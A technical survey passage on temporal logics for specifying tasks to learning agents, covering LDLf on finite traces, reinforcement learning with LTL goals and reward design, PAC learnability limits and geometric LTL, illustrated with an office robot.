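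Regular expressions alone are awkward because they have no operators for "and" or "not". Suppose the robot must pick up coffee, visit the office and visit its charger, in any order. In LTLf this is F c ∧ F o ∧ F b. If no two of these events share a step, the obvious regular expression lists all six orders, beginning with true*; c; true*; o; true*; b; true*. With seven errands, it would list 5,040. Negation is also awkward to express. A rule that the robot must not be at the office one step after picking up coffee is G(c → ¬X o) in LTLf. As a regular expression it is (¬c + c; c*; (¬c ∧ ¬o))*; c*, assuming that c and o never coincide.

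De Giacomo and Vardi point out that if the expressions also allow intersection and complement, deciding whether any trace matches a given expression is nonelementary. This means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as $2^{2^{2^n}}$, bounds the computation.

### Paths along a trace

Their alternative, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators and keeps "and" and "not" outside. The syntax comes from propositional dynamic logic, a logic of programs from the 1970s, and Vardi had proposed a version for infinite traces in 2011. Industrial specification languages such as Intel's ForSpec already combined LTL with regular expressions. The grammar is

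$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \land \varphi \mid \langle\rho\rangle\varphi$$
$$\rho ::= \alpha \mid \varphi? \mid \rho + \rho \mid \rho;\rho \mid \rho^*$$

where $\alpha$ is any formula without temporal operators. The expressions $\rho$ are path expressions, and each describes ways of moving forward along the trace:

- $\alpha$ leads from step $i$ to step $i+1$ if $\alpha$ is true at step $i$.
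- $\varphi?$, a test, leads from step $i$ to step $i$ itself if $\varphi$ is true there.
- $\rho_1 + \rho_2$ leads from $i$ to $j$ if $\rho_1$ or $\rho_2$ does.
- $\rho_1;\rho_2$ leads from $i$ to $j$ if $\rho_1$ leads from $i$ to some $k$ and $\rho_2$ leads from $k$ to $j$.
- $\rho^*$ leads from $i$ to $j$ if $i = j$ or if some number of repetitions of $\rho$ does.

The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at step $i$ if ρ leads from $i$ to at least one step where φ is true. The formula [ρ]φ, short for ¬⟨ρ⟩¬φ, is true if φ is true at every step to which ρ leads, or if ρ leads nowhere. For example, (true; true)* leads from step 0 to steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. So ⟨(true; true)*⟩o requires an office visit at some even-numbered step, and [(true; true)*]b requires the robot to be at its charger at every even-numbered step. Wolper had proved that LTL cannot express this second requirement.

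The LTLf operators become short path expressions:

| LTLf | LDLf | Path |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | ⟨true⟩φ | move one step |
| N φ | [true]φ | move one step, if there is one |
| F φ | ⟨true*⟩φ | move any number of steps |
| G φ | [true*]φ | move any number of steps |
| φ U ψ | ⟨(φ?; true)*⟩ψ | check φ, move one step, and repeat |

The response formula G(c → F o) is therefore [true*](c → ⟨true*⟩o). The 2013 paper writes φ U ψ as ⟨φ*⟩ψ, which works only if φ has no temporal operators. De Giacomo and Vardi give the version with a test in their 2015 paper on synthesis.

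### One position past the end

Under the 2013 rules, a path reads a label by moving to the next step and cannot go past the last step, so no path can read the last label. The paper translates a regular expression ρ as ⟨ρ⟩last, which applies ρ to every label except the last. As a result, ⟨(true; true)*⟩last is true on a run with three labels and false on a run with two, the reverse of what the expression requires. The 2015 paper avoids the problem by assuming that every trace ends with an extra marker, which the expression does not have to match.

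De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, introduced a variant that needs no marker, and Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, define it more cleanly. Here a path may lead one position past the last step. A new constant, tt, is true at every position, including the extra one, and ff is its negation. The path expression "true", by contrast, needs a label to read. The formula

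$$\text{end} = [\text{true}]\,\textit{ff}$$

is therefore true only past the last step, where there is nothing left to read. A regular expression ρ becomes ⟨ρ⟩end, and the path now reads the whole run. The last step itself is ⟨true⟩end.

These definitions also cover the empty trace, where position 0 is already past the end. De Giacomo and colleagues find this convenient when they combine monitors.

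In this variant, b is short for ⟨b⟩tt, "there is a label here and it contains b", so ¬b is true at the extra position past the end. On a run spent entirely at the charger, ⟨true*⟩¬b is therefore true, although F ¬b is false in LTLf. Padding a finite trace with "end" labels caused the same problem, and the same fix works here. F φ becomes ⟨true*⟩(φ ∧ ¬end), with the same addition for X and U, and G φ becomes [true*](φ ∨ end). A designer can write ⟨¬b⟩tt to require an actual label without b.

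### Taking turns

Suppose the robot can carry one cup at a time, so pick-ups and deliveries must alternate until the run ends. Let w stand for ¬c ∧ ¬o, a step with neither event, and let D be one complete delivery:

$$D = w^*;\ c;\ w^*;\ o$$

The task is then ⟨D*; w*⟩end. (It also forbids waiting in the office after a delivery, because o would be true twice in a row.) Despite the repetition, LTLf can express this task, because c and o never share a label in this office:

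$$(\neg o\ W\ c) \land G(c \to X(\neg c\ U\ o)) \land G(o \to N(\neg o\ W\ c)).$$

If two colleagues take turns receiving the coffee, and the run should end after both have had the same number of cups, the task becomes ⟨(D; D)*; w*⟩end. In the run below, the office is two moves from the coffee machine. Each row shows whether the formulas would be true if the run stopped at that step.

| Last step | Label | ⟨D*; w*⟩end | ⟨(D; D)*; w*⟩end |
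|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | true | true |
| 1 | {c} | false | false |
| 2 | {} | false | false |
| 3 | {o} | true | false |
| 4 | {} | true | false |
| 5 | {c} | false | false |
| 6 | {} | false | false |
| 7 | {o} | true | true |
| 8 | {b} | true | true |

On the full run, the first D matches steps 0 to 3, the second D matches steps 4 to 7, and w* matches step 8. The path then reaches position 9, where end is true. If the run stops at step 4, one delivery is unpaired, so the second formula is false.

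No LTLf formula can express the second task, because it would have to distinguish even from odd numbers of identical deliveries. A DFA for the task needs only five states: two with no coffee waiting, two with coffee waiting, and one for runs that have broken the rule. The first task needs three states, so on the grid of 108 cells, the number of pairs of cell and automaton state rises from 324 for the first task to 540 for the second.

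### More power, the same complexity class

LDLf can express every property that a regular expression or a finite automaton can. Equivalently, it has the same expressive power as monadic second-order logic on finite traces, which extends first-order logic with statements about sets of steps. For example, a trace has an even number of steps exactly when some set contains the first step and every second step after it, but not the last.

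Translating an LTLf formula or a regular expression into LDLf takes time proportional to its length. Translating LDLf back into a regular expression with De Giacomo and Vardi's method can give a result doubly exponentially longer than the formula, so it matters in practice that regular expressions lack "and" and "not".

Deciding whether some finite trace satisfies an LDLf formula is PSPACE-complete, just as for LTLf. The proof builds an alternating automaton, in which a state may require several successor states to accept the rest of the run, not just one of them. Its states are parts of the formula, and their number grows only in proportion to the formula's length. The transitions come from rules much like those of progression, such as

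$$\langle\rho_1;\rho_2\rangle\varphi = \langle\rho_1\rangle\langle\rho_2\rangle\varphi \qquad \langle\rho^*\rangle\varphi = \varphi \lor \langle\rho\rangle\langle\rho^*\rangle\varphi.$$

For ⟨(true; true)*⟩end, reading one label leaves ⟨true⟩⟨(true; true)*⟩end, and reading another restores the original formula. The automaton accepts if the run stops there, because end is true, but rejects if the run stops one label earlier, because the remaining "true" has no label to match.

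Negation takes little computation because it never applies to a path expression as a whole. Moving a negation inwards only swaps ⟨ρ⟩ and [ρ], whereas complementing a regular expression can require an exponentially larger automaton each time.

The DFA can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, as for LTLf. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues describe one construction for both logics, starting from the alternating automaton, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

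### How often the extra power matters

Brafman and colleagues argue from these bounds that a designer can move to LDLf without any extra worst-case cost. They also value its brevity. In one of their examples, a physician repeatedly checks a patient and then updates the record, and uploads the updated records from time to time and always at the end:

$$\langle((\text{check};\ \text{update})^*;\ \text{upload})^*\rangle\text{end}$$

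Their LTLf version has five parts joined by "and", and it is equivalent only if exactly one of the three activities happens at each step. They add that there may be no equivalent LTLf formula if activities can coincide, "as in the limit case" where all three are always true. That case doesn't support the point, because the pattern then matches every run. A better example is an office where checking and updating always happen together and never during an upload. The formula then requires an even number of such steps before each upload, which LTLf cannot express.

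Another of their examples requires a robot to get permission before each entry to a restricted area. They say this requirement has no easy translation into LTLf. However, if permission and entry never occur in the same step, the requirement is Declare's alternate precedence pattern (with weak next), the same pattern that requires a new coffee before every office visit.

LDLf also suits instructions written like a program. "While α, do ρ" is the path (α?; ρ)*; ¬α?, and "if α then ρ₁, else ρ₂" is (α?; ρ₁) + (¬α?; ρ₂). For instance, if b means that the robot is at its charger, the path (¬b?; true)*; b? ends when the robot first arrives there.

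Monitoring is another reason to use LDLf. De Giacomo and colleagues want formulas for verdicts such as "the rule is permanently violated", so that a second rule can require compensation when the first one fails. They take the automaton for the rule, mark as accepting every state that can reach an accepting state, convert the result into a regular expression and place it inside ⟨ ⟩end. The resulting formula describes the prefixes that can still be extended to satisfy the rule. They implemented this in ProM, a widely used program for analysing business processes. If the rule is an LTLf formula, LTLf can always describe these prefixes too, although they claim that in general it cannot. Changing which states accept does not change the transitions, so a counter-free DFA stays counter-free and an equivalent LTLf formula exists. LDLf makes the formula easier to construct.

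Learning experiments have seldom needed the extra expressive power of LDLf. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) allows LDLf formulas as extra rewards for a learning agent, but its formula for visiting coloured cells in order is in LTLf. Brafman and colleagues also rewrite twelve reward conditions from the older planning papers in LDLf, and none of them requires counting in cycles. For tasks like these, the reason to use LDLf is convenience. A designer needs its extra power when the labels cannot distinguish events that play different roles, as with the two colleagues' coffees.

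### Tools and notation

LDLf has less software support than LTLf. De Giacomo and Favorito (2021), in *Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata*, present the translator Lydia as the first scalable and practical tool to cover all of LDLf. Lydia builds a DFA for each of the smallest parts of a formula and combines them from the bottom up. This method has nonelementary worst-case complexity, which exceeds the doubly exponential bound, but Favorito (2021), in *Compositional LTLf/LDLf-to-DFA*, reports that it "works fairly well in practice".

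Other translators accept a narrower range of input. Fuggitti's *LTLf2DFA* (2019) accepts LTLf and PPLTL, and *LTLF2DFA*, in the automata library Spot, accepts LTLf. *Engineering an LTLf synthesis tool* (Duret-Lutz, 2025) describes a program, also built for LTLf, that outperforms existing ones on the paper's benchmarks.

The tools also use different syntax for formulas. *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (Favorito, 2020) proposed a common notation for LTLf, LDLf and their pure-past versions that can be typed on an ordinary keyboard. In this notation, the robot's even-step office visit is written `<(true;true)*;o>tt`, where `true` and `tt` are distinct. For LTLf, the grammar uses `X` for weak next and `X[!]` for strong next, so a formula copied from a paper where `X` means strong next changes its meaning at the last step.

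## 2014 to 2026: learning to satisfy goals that never end

Suppose the office robot must keep returning to its charger and to the office for ever, without entering a hazard:

$$G F b \land G F o \land G \neg h$$

On a finite trace, this formula would require the robot to be at the charger and at the office at the same last step. The goal only makes sense on infinite traces, so the designer needs full LTL. Training an agent on full LTL usually means looking for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability over infinite runs:

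$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\sigma \models \varphi)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the trace of a run in which the agent follows the policy $\pi$.

This objective does not depend on how often the robot charges, as long as it never stops returning to its charger. A robot that visits once every million steps satisfies G F b as fully as one that visits every ten. So does a robot that visits at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, although its waits keep doubling. A finite episode cannot show whether a robot will keep charging or has stopped for good, because any finite prefix can be extended to satisfy or violate G F b.

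A designer could add a deadline, such as a charger visit in every ten consecutive steps. This rule is easier to test because a finite run can break it. But suppose even the best policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the deadline in each round. It then meets the deadline for 1,000 rounds with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 0.37, and forever with probability zero. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of zero, so the objective cannot be used to rank them. G F b, by contrast, tolerates any number of late visits. To encourage speed without a deadline, designers can add a separate reward for it or use one of the later logics that score early satisfaction more highly.

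### From an endless goal to a place to reach

If the environment has finitely many states, an infinite goal reduces to a finite one. As with the coffee errand, the learner pairs each environment state with a state of an automaton for the formula. With probability 1, a robot whose policy depends only on the current pair eventually enters a set of pairs that it never leaves, and it visits every pair in that set infinitely often. If the set includes both charger and office visits, and the robot has entered no hazard, the run satisfies the patrol formula with probability 1. If the set is missing at least one of the two kinds of visit, the run violates the formula.

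An accepting end component is a set of pairs in which a robot can stay forever and satisfy the formula. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching such a set. Finding these sets requires knowing which transitions are possible but not their exact probabilities, and a learning agent knows neither at the start.

### Two patrols from 2014

In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) trained an agent on a formula of this form, G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬C, where A, B and C are regions of a 5×5 grid. Each action aims diagonally. For example, "upper right" moves the agent right with probability 0.4, moves it up with probability 0.4, and leaves it in place with probability 0.2. Because the agent could stay in place for ever, no policy satisfies the formula on every run, but some policy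 satisfies it with probability 1.

The problem had 150 pairs of cell and automaton state. The agent received a reward of 500 in pairs that the automaton must visit infinitely often and −500 in pairs that it may visit only finitely often, with a discount factor of 0.98. It acted at random for 600 trials, and the automaton reset to its starting state every 200 steps. Without these resets, a single visit to C would have made further positive rewards impossible. The paper shows a path of 1,000 steps under the learned policy. This path can show the agent patrolling but not that it will keep doing so, so Sadigh and colleagues also describe how to check a policy by examining the sets of pairs in which its runs end up.

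Their second experiment concerned traffic lights at two junctions. With $x_i$ for the number of vehicles queuing on road $i$, the main part of the formula was

$$F G (x_1 \le 30 \land x_2 \le 30) \land G F (x_3 \le 10) \land G F (x_4 \le 10).$$

Another part of the formula required one light to stay red for at least three 15-second steps whenever it changed from green. A controller with fixed timings failed. A controller computed from an approximate traffic model did better, and after further learning it "empirically often" satisfied the formula. This judgement is based on sample runs, which cannot show that a queue stays short for ever.

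Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, had their agent estimate the transition probabilities and plan with the estimates. Their robot patrolled a 10×10 grid under the formula

$$G F (r_1 \land F (r_2 \land F r_3)) \land G \neg r_4$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are places to watch and $r_4$ marks unsafe cells. The nesting looks as if it fixes an order, but it doesn't. A robot that visits the places in the order 3, 2, 1, over and over, also satisfies the formula, because every visit to the first place still has a later visit to the second and then the third. The first part is equivalent to G F r₁ ∧ G F r₂ ∧ G F r₃.

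The grid had four kinds of ground. The probability that a move reached the intended cell ranged from 0.75 on the worst sand to 0.95 on the best pavement. After 155,089 steps and about 27 minutes of computing, the robot had visited every state often enough to stop learning. Fu and Topcu, who knew the true probabilities, confirmed that the learned policy was optimal.

They also proved a general guarantee that, with high probability, the learned policy's chance of success is within a chosen margin of the best possible after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the environment and a horizon $T$. By time $T$, the best policy's chance of having reached an accepting end component is almost as high as it will ever be. The patrol itself continues after $T$, which was 50 in the robot experiment. In a new environment, $T$ depends on probabilities the agent has not yet learned, and no finite amount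 of experience rules out a rare transition that changes which policy is best.

### Rewards that favour the wrong policy

Sadigh and colleagues had published a proof that their rewards lead to a policy with satisfaction probability 1 whenever such a policy exists, provided that the discount factor and the penalty are large enough. Hahn, Perez and colleagues found counterexamples to this claim in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

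One of them, adapted to the office, takes place on a 2×2 grid. The robot starts in the top left cell, with the charger to its right, the office below it and a hazard in the opposite corner. It has to settle at either the charger or the office:

$$(F G b \lor F G o) \land G \neg h$$

The action "rest" keeps the robot where it is, and "go" moves it to the other cell in its row or the other cell in its column, each with probability 1/2. The best policy is to go once and then rest, which always succeeds. However, the 2014 method trains one policy with rewards for settling at the charger and another with rewards for settling at the office. Under the charger policy, a robot that lands at the office leaves again, and half the time it moves straight into the hazard. It reaches the charger with probability 2/3, and the policy trained for the office does no better.

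The other counterexample concerns how often the robot charges. In a simplified version, one route lets it charge every ten steps for ever. With probability one half, a second route lets it charge at every step; otherwise, that route strands it away from the charger. The first route satisfies G F b with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. But with a reward of 1 per visit, the average reward per step is 0.1 on the first route and 0.5 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns are about 9.5 and 49.5. In the earlier choice between the corridor and the lift, a high enough discount factor led the agent to the safer option, but here the risky route's expected return remains roughly five times as high however close the discount factor is to 1. A penalty cannot help either, because no single step of a stranded run violates the formula.

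Hahn and colleagues avoid the first problem with a different automaton. The 2014 papers used deterministic Rabin automata, which accept a run if it meets any one of several conditions, so a reward function based on one condition can miss the others. A Büchi automaton has only one condition, but for formulas such as F G b it has to guess the future. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton guesses only in its first part and is deterministic once it moves to the second, which contains all the accepting states. The guess becomes an extra action for the agent. For F G b, the robot chooses when to guess that it will stay at its charger for good, and the automaton rejects the run if the robot later leaves. The agent is rewarded when the automaton visits an accepting state or, in some papers, takes a transition marked as accepting. The patrol formula needs no guess, because the automaton can check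 for the charger, then the office, and accept each time the robot completes a round.

To solve the frequency problem, Hahn and colleagues end the run with a small probability $1-\zeta$ at each accepting transition and count an ended run as a success. A robot that completes infinitely many rounds succeeds with probability 1, however slow it is, while one that stops after 20 rounds succeeds with probability $1-\zeta^{20}$, which is 0.88 for $\zeta = 0.9$ but only 0.002 for $\zeta = 0.9999$. They prove that above some threshold for $\zeta$, the policy most likely to end the run also has the highest satisfaction probability.

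One of their tests contains this trap. The agent chooses between two chains of states. One has accepting transitions all along it but leads to a dead end, while the other has none until it reaches a place where the agent can succeed for ever. With 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and a low $\zeta$, the learner rated the two chains equally and chose between them at random, giving a satisfaction probability of 0.5. With a high enough $\zeta$, it chose correctly every time. Across 21 models with between 3 and 122 states, a model checker with full access to each environment confirmed the probabilities that the agent had learned. This is a much stronger test than watching sample runs, but it requires a known environment small enough to analyse. In 19 of the models, the highest satisfaction probability was 1, and some of the goals only required the agent to reach a place once.

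### Discounting visits instead of steps

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out a practical problem with learning without discounting. Suppose all value estimates start at 1 and the robot is stranded in a cell where it earns nothing. Each update sets the cell's estimate to that of the best next cell, which is the same cell, so the estimate stays at 1 forever, although the cell's true value is 0.

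Their solution uses two discount factors. In accepting states, the agent receives a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ and discounts the future by $\gamma_B$. In all other states it receives nothing and discounts by $\gamma$, which is much closer to 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, with $1-\gamma$ shrinking faster than $1-\gamma_B$, the expected return approaches the satisfaction probability.

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) suggests discounting only when the agent receives a positive reward, so that the time between visits does not reduce the value of later rewards. The table applies three criteria to a robot with the goal G F b that starts at its charger and returns at regular intervals. The last two columns use a reward of 0.01 per visit and a discount factor of 0.99 at the charger.

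| Steps between visits | Satisfaction probability | Average reward, at 1 per visit | Return with γ = 0.9999 elsewhere | Return with no discount elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.096 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 |

With any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, the two-factor method still favours speed. A robot that is stranded with probability one half and otherwise charges at every step has an expected return of 0.5, which is higher than that of a robot certain to charge every 1,000 steps. Raising $\gamma$ close enough to 1 reverses this order. Removing the discount between visits also gives the right order, but the problem with stranded cells can return.

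A robot on patrol must also not earn endless rewards by staying at its charger. *LCRL* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022) describes a software tool that prevents this by keeping a list of the conditions still to meet. For the patrol, a charger visit earns a reward and removes the charger from the list, so the next reward must come from the office. Once the robot has met every condition, the list starts again. One of the tool's examples uses the "settle in either place" formula on a 40×40 grid with slippery ground. By default, the tool trains for 2,500 episodes of at most 4,000 steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logics*, by the same three researchers, presents a version for neural networks. It had near-perfect success rates at balancing a pole on a cart and driving a simulated Mars rover, while standard reinforcement learning failed.

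### An ordinary reward beside the formula

Many policies can satisfy a patrol formula equally well, so a designer can use an ordinary reward to choose among them, but then there may be no best policy. Suppose the robot earns a reward for every step it works away from its charger, and must satisfy G F b. Delaying the next charge by one more step always increases the return, but delaying it forever violates the formula. Restricting the robot to finitely many policies, such as those with one fixed action for each pair of cell and automaton state, guarantees that a best one exists.

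Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, maximise a discounted reward while treating the formula as a "hard" requirement that the policy must satisfy with probability 1. Their method needs the transition probabilities, so it is a planning method rather than a learning one. Earlier planners for patrolling robots maximised the average reward, which doesn't count rewards collected before the robot settles into a routine. Bozkurt (2024), in *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, has a learning agent put safety first, then the remaining LTL goals, then the quality of control.

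*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) adds the two objectives. The agent maximises $R + \lambda V$, where $R$ is the ordinary return and $V$ is a return for visits to accepting states, discounted only at those visits. If there is a gap in $V$ between the best policies and all others, a large enough $\lambda$ gives the formula priority. The size of this gap is usually unknown, so the designer has to tune $\lambda$.

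In one of Shah and colleagues' environments, the agent must keep visiting red, green and yellow regions forever and avoid a blue one, while small purple regions give an ordinary reward. Under the plain sum, the agent earns nothing from the formula until it happens to visit all three regions and avoid blue, and it learned to collect the purple rewards and ignore the formula. Shah and colleagues therefore list the cycles in the automaton that pass through accepting states, find the one on which the agent has made the most progress, and reward each step along it. The agent then receives a reward for reaching red, more for yellow, and so on. In three environments with continuous movement, this worked better than earlier ways of shaping the reward.

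Researchers have also returned to average reward, using it more carefully. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that Markovian rewards cannot in general turn an LTL goal into an average-reward problem with the same optimal policies, but that a reward machine with finite memory can. The paper also gives an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in the limit, though without a guarantee of how good the policy is after any particular number of steps.

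### When rewards are rare

Rewards for completed rounds are hard to find by chance, and two recent methods address this without adding intermediate goals. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, use simulators that can calculate how a small change in an action would change the outcome. Ordinary labels don't work for this, because a proposition such as "the robot is at the charger" jumps from false to true. The method therefore replaces each label with a probability. If a proposition is true when some measurement $g$ is positive, its soft label is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, which is 0.12 at $g = -2$, 0.5 at $g = 0$ and 0.88 at $g = 2$. The automaton's state also becomes a set of probabilities, so a robot's expected reward rises as it moves closer to the charger, even before it arrives. In their robot simulations, agents trained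 this way earned more reward and learned faster than agents trained with ordinary labels.

In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) instead have the agent track its uncertainty about the environment. In small environments, it counts the outcomes of each action and turns the counts into a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities. Before acting, it simulates many futures in environments drawn from that distribution, and abandons a simulation as soon as the automaton can no longer accept. This lets it weigh the value of exploring against the risk of failing the task. Hau and Abate report higher satisfaction rates from less experience than methods that learn without a model, and fewer violations of the formula during training.

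## 2017: temporal operators that expire at random

A reward function that works in one environment can fail in another. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compared a reward function to a program, the environment to its input and the resulting policy to its output, and they wanted programs that work on every input. They thought temporal formulas suited this better than rewards, but found LTL too unforgiving for a learning agent. Their alternative, geometric LTL (GLTL), gives each temporal operator a time limit that expires at random.

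### A penalty that stops working

Their argument against rewards uses a choice between two routes. In an office version of the example, the robot must reach the office without entering a hazard, written ¬h U o. One route crosses a wet floor, which counts as a hazard, for one step and then reaches the office. The other passes an open stairwell. With probability $1-p$ the robot gets past it and reaches the office on the next step, and with probability $p$ it falls in and stays in the hazard forever. The wet-floor route always violates the formula, so the stairwell route is better for every $p$ below 1.

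Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office and $-r$ for every step in a hazard, with a discount factor of 0.8. Counting from the first step after the choice, the expected returns are

$$\text{wet floor: } -r + 0.8 \qquad \text{stairwell: } 0.8(1-p) - p(r + 0.8r + 0.64r + \dots) = 0.8(1-p) - 5pr.$$

The stairwell route has the higher return when

$$r(1-5p) > 0.8p.$$

If $p$ is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough; if $p$ is 0.19, it must exceed 3.04. Once $p$ reaches 0.2, the left side is zero or negative for every positive $r$, so no penalty works. Increasing the penalty makes an endless stay in a hazard worse by five times as much as it does one certain step. At $p = 0.3$, the inequality holds only if $r$ is below −0.48, which means rewarding the robot for entering hazards.

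For a general discount factor $\gamma$, penalties stop working at $p = 1-\gamma$. A designer could therefore lower $\gamma$, but the choice between the corridor and the lift required raising it. In both cases, the right value depends on probabilities that the designer doesn't know.

One bit of memory that records whether the robot has entered a hazard removes the difficulty. The robot receives its reward at the office only if it has not entered one. The route across the wet floor then earns 0 and the stairwell route earns $0.8(1-p)$, which is higher for every $p$ below 1. The DFA for ¬h U o already contains this bit, so the example supports using temporal formulas in general but gives no reason to make their operators expire.

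*On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) shows a similar problem with a robot on a slippery grid that has a goal and some water. If the penalty for water is too small, the robot wades through it to save time. If the penalty is too large, the robot never leaves its starting cell. Penalties between about 0.5 and 4 work best, but this range shifts when the discount factor changes from 0.8 to 0.9.

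### The fragility of "for ever"

The reason for expiry is a problem with formulas such as G ¬h. Suppose a robot in a safe place can choose between two actions, one that keeps it there with probability 1 at every step and one that does so with probability 0.9999. If it always takes the first, it satisfies G ¬h with probability 1. If it always takes the second, the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps is $0.9999^n$, which is about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and 0.00005 after 100,000, and tends to zero. A difference of 0.0001 per step therefore changes the probability of satisfying G ¬h from 1 to 0.

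No amount of practice is sure to reveal such a difference. A robot that has tried an action 10,000 times without an accident cannot conclude that the action is perfectly safe, because an action that is safe with probability 0.9999 would produce the same record 37% of the time. A million trials would expose that action, but not one that fails once in a billion trials.

Discounted rewards are much less sensitive to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities. With a reward of 1 for each safe step and a discount factor of 0.9, the two actions have returns of 10 and about 9.99. Littman and colleagues cite the simulation lemma, a general result that a good enough estimate of the transition probabilities always leads to a nearly optimal policy under discounted rewards, but LTL has no such lemma.

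Like the charging deadline in the previous section, G ¬h also gives every imperfect action the same score, zero.

### What an agent can learn with a guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that this problem affects almost all of LTL. They required a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, the agent must find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of steps it needs may grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, and must not depend on the transition probabilities. They proved that such learning is possible if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ labels of any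 trace determine whether it satisfies the formula. "At the office within ten steps" is finitary, but F o, G ¬h, G F b and the coffee errand are not.

Their proof for F o uses two environments that look the same at first. Imagine a robot facing two jammed doors, each of which opens with probability $p$ at every attempt. One leads to the office and the other to a room with no way out, but the robot doesn't know which is which. The best policy is to keep trying the office door, which succeeds with probability 1 however small $p$ is. Until a door opens, however, the robot can only guess. To meet the guarantee, it needs at least

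$$\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. With $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 1,600 attempts for $p = 0.001$ and 1.6 million for $p = 0.000001$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of attempts is enough. Yang and colleagues construct a similar pair of environments for every formula that is not finitary. They also tested existing LTL learning methods on the pair for F o, and the number of steps needed for reliable learning rose steeply as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

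The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so a designer who knows something about the environment can avoid it. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) attributes a similar impossibility entirely to transitions whose probability can be arbitrarily small, and makes learning possible by assuming a known lower bound on all nonzero probabilities. If that bound is 0.001, 10,000 trials without an accident are strong evidence that an action is perfectly safe, because an unsafe one would go that long without an accident at most 0.005% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) lists other quantities that PAC guarantees for LTL have relied on, such as the time an environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

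The theorem still applies when the earlier learning methods use higher parameter values. Yang and colleagues point out that the threshold for Hahn and colleagues' $\zeta$, for instance, depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

### Windows that close at random

Geometric LTL changes the objective instead. Each F, G and U has a window, which always includes the current step. After each step, the window continues with probability $m$ and closes with probability $1-m$. Its average length is $1/(1-m)$ steps, which is 10 for $m = 0.9$ and 100 for $m = 0.99$. For formulas without nested temporal operators, the meanings are:

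- $F_m\varphi$: φ is true at some step in the window.
- $G_m\varphi$: φ is true at every step in the window.
- $\varphi\ U_m\ \psi$: ψ is true at some step in the window, and φ is true at every step before that.

A trace now satisfies a formula with some probability, because the windows are random. If the robot first reaches the office at step $n$, the window for $F_m o$ is still open with probability $m^n$. This probability equals the discounted return from a single reward of 1 on arrival, with $m$ as the discount factor. If the robot first enters a hazard at step $n$, it satisfies $G_m\neg h$ with probability $1-m^n$.

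The value of $G_m\neg h$ for the robot in the safe place follows from a short equation. Let $V$ be the probability of success while the robot is safe, and $p$ the probability that its action keeps it safe. The window closes after the current step with probability $1-m$, which counts as success. Otherwise, the robot must survive the next move, after which it is back where it started. So

$$V = (1-m) + m\,p\,V, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V = \frac{1-m}{1-mp}.$$

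| Chance the window continues | p = 1 | p = 0.9999 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.9 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.526 |
| m = 0.99 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.503 | 0.092 |
| m = 0.9999 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| LTL (no expiry) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $m = 0.9$, mistaking a safety probability of 0.9999 for 1 lowers the agent's value by less than 0.001. Unlike G ¬h, the value also ranks imperfect actions. Longer windows bring the values closer to those under LTL, but they require more accurate estimates because the steepest slope of $V$, $m/(1-m)$, rises from 9 at $m = 0.9$ to 9,999 at $m = 0.9999$.

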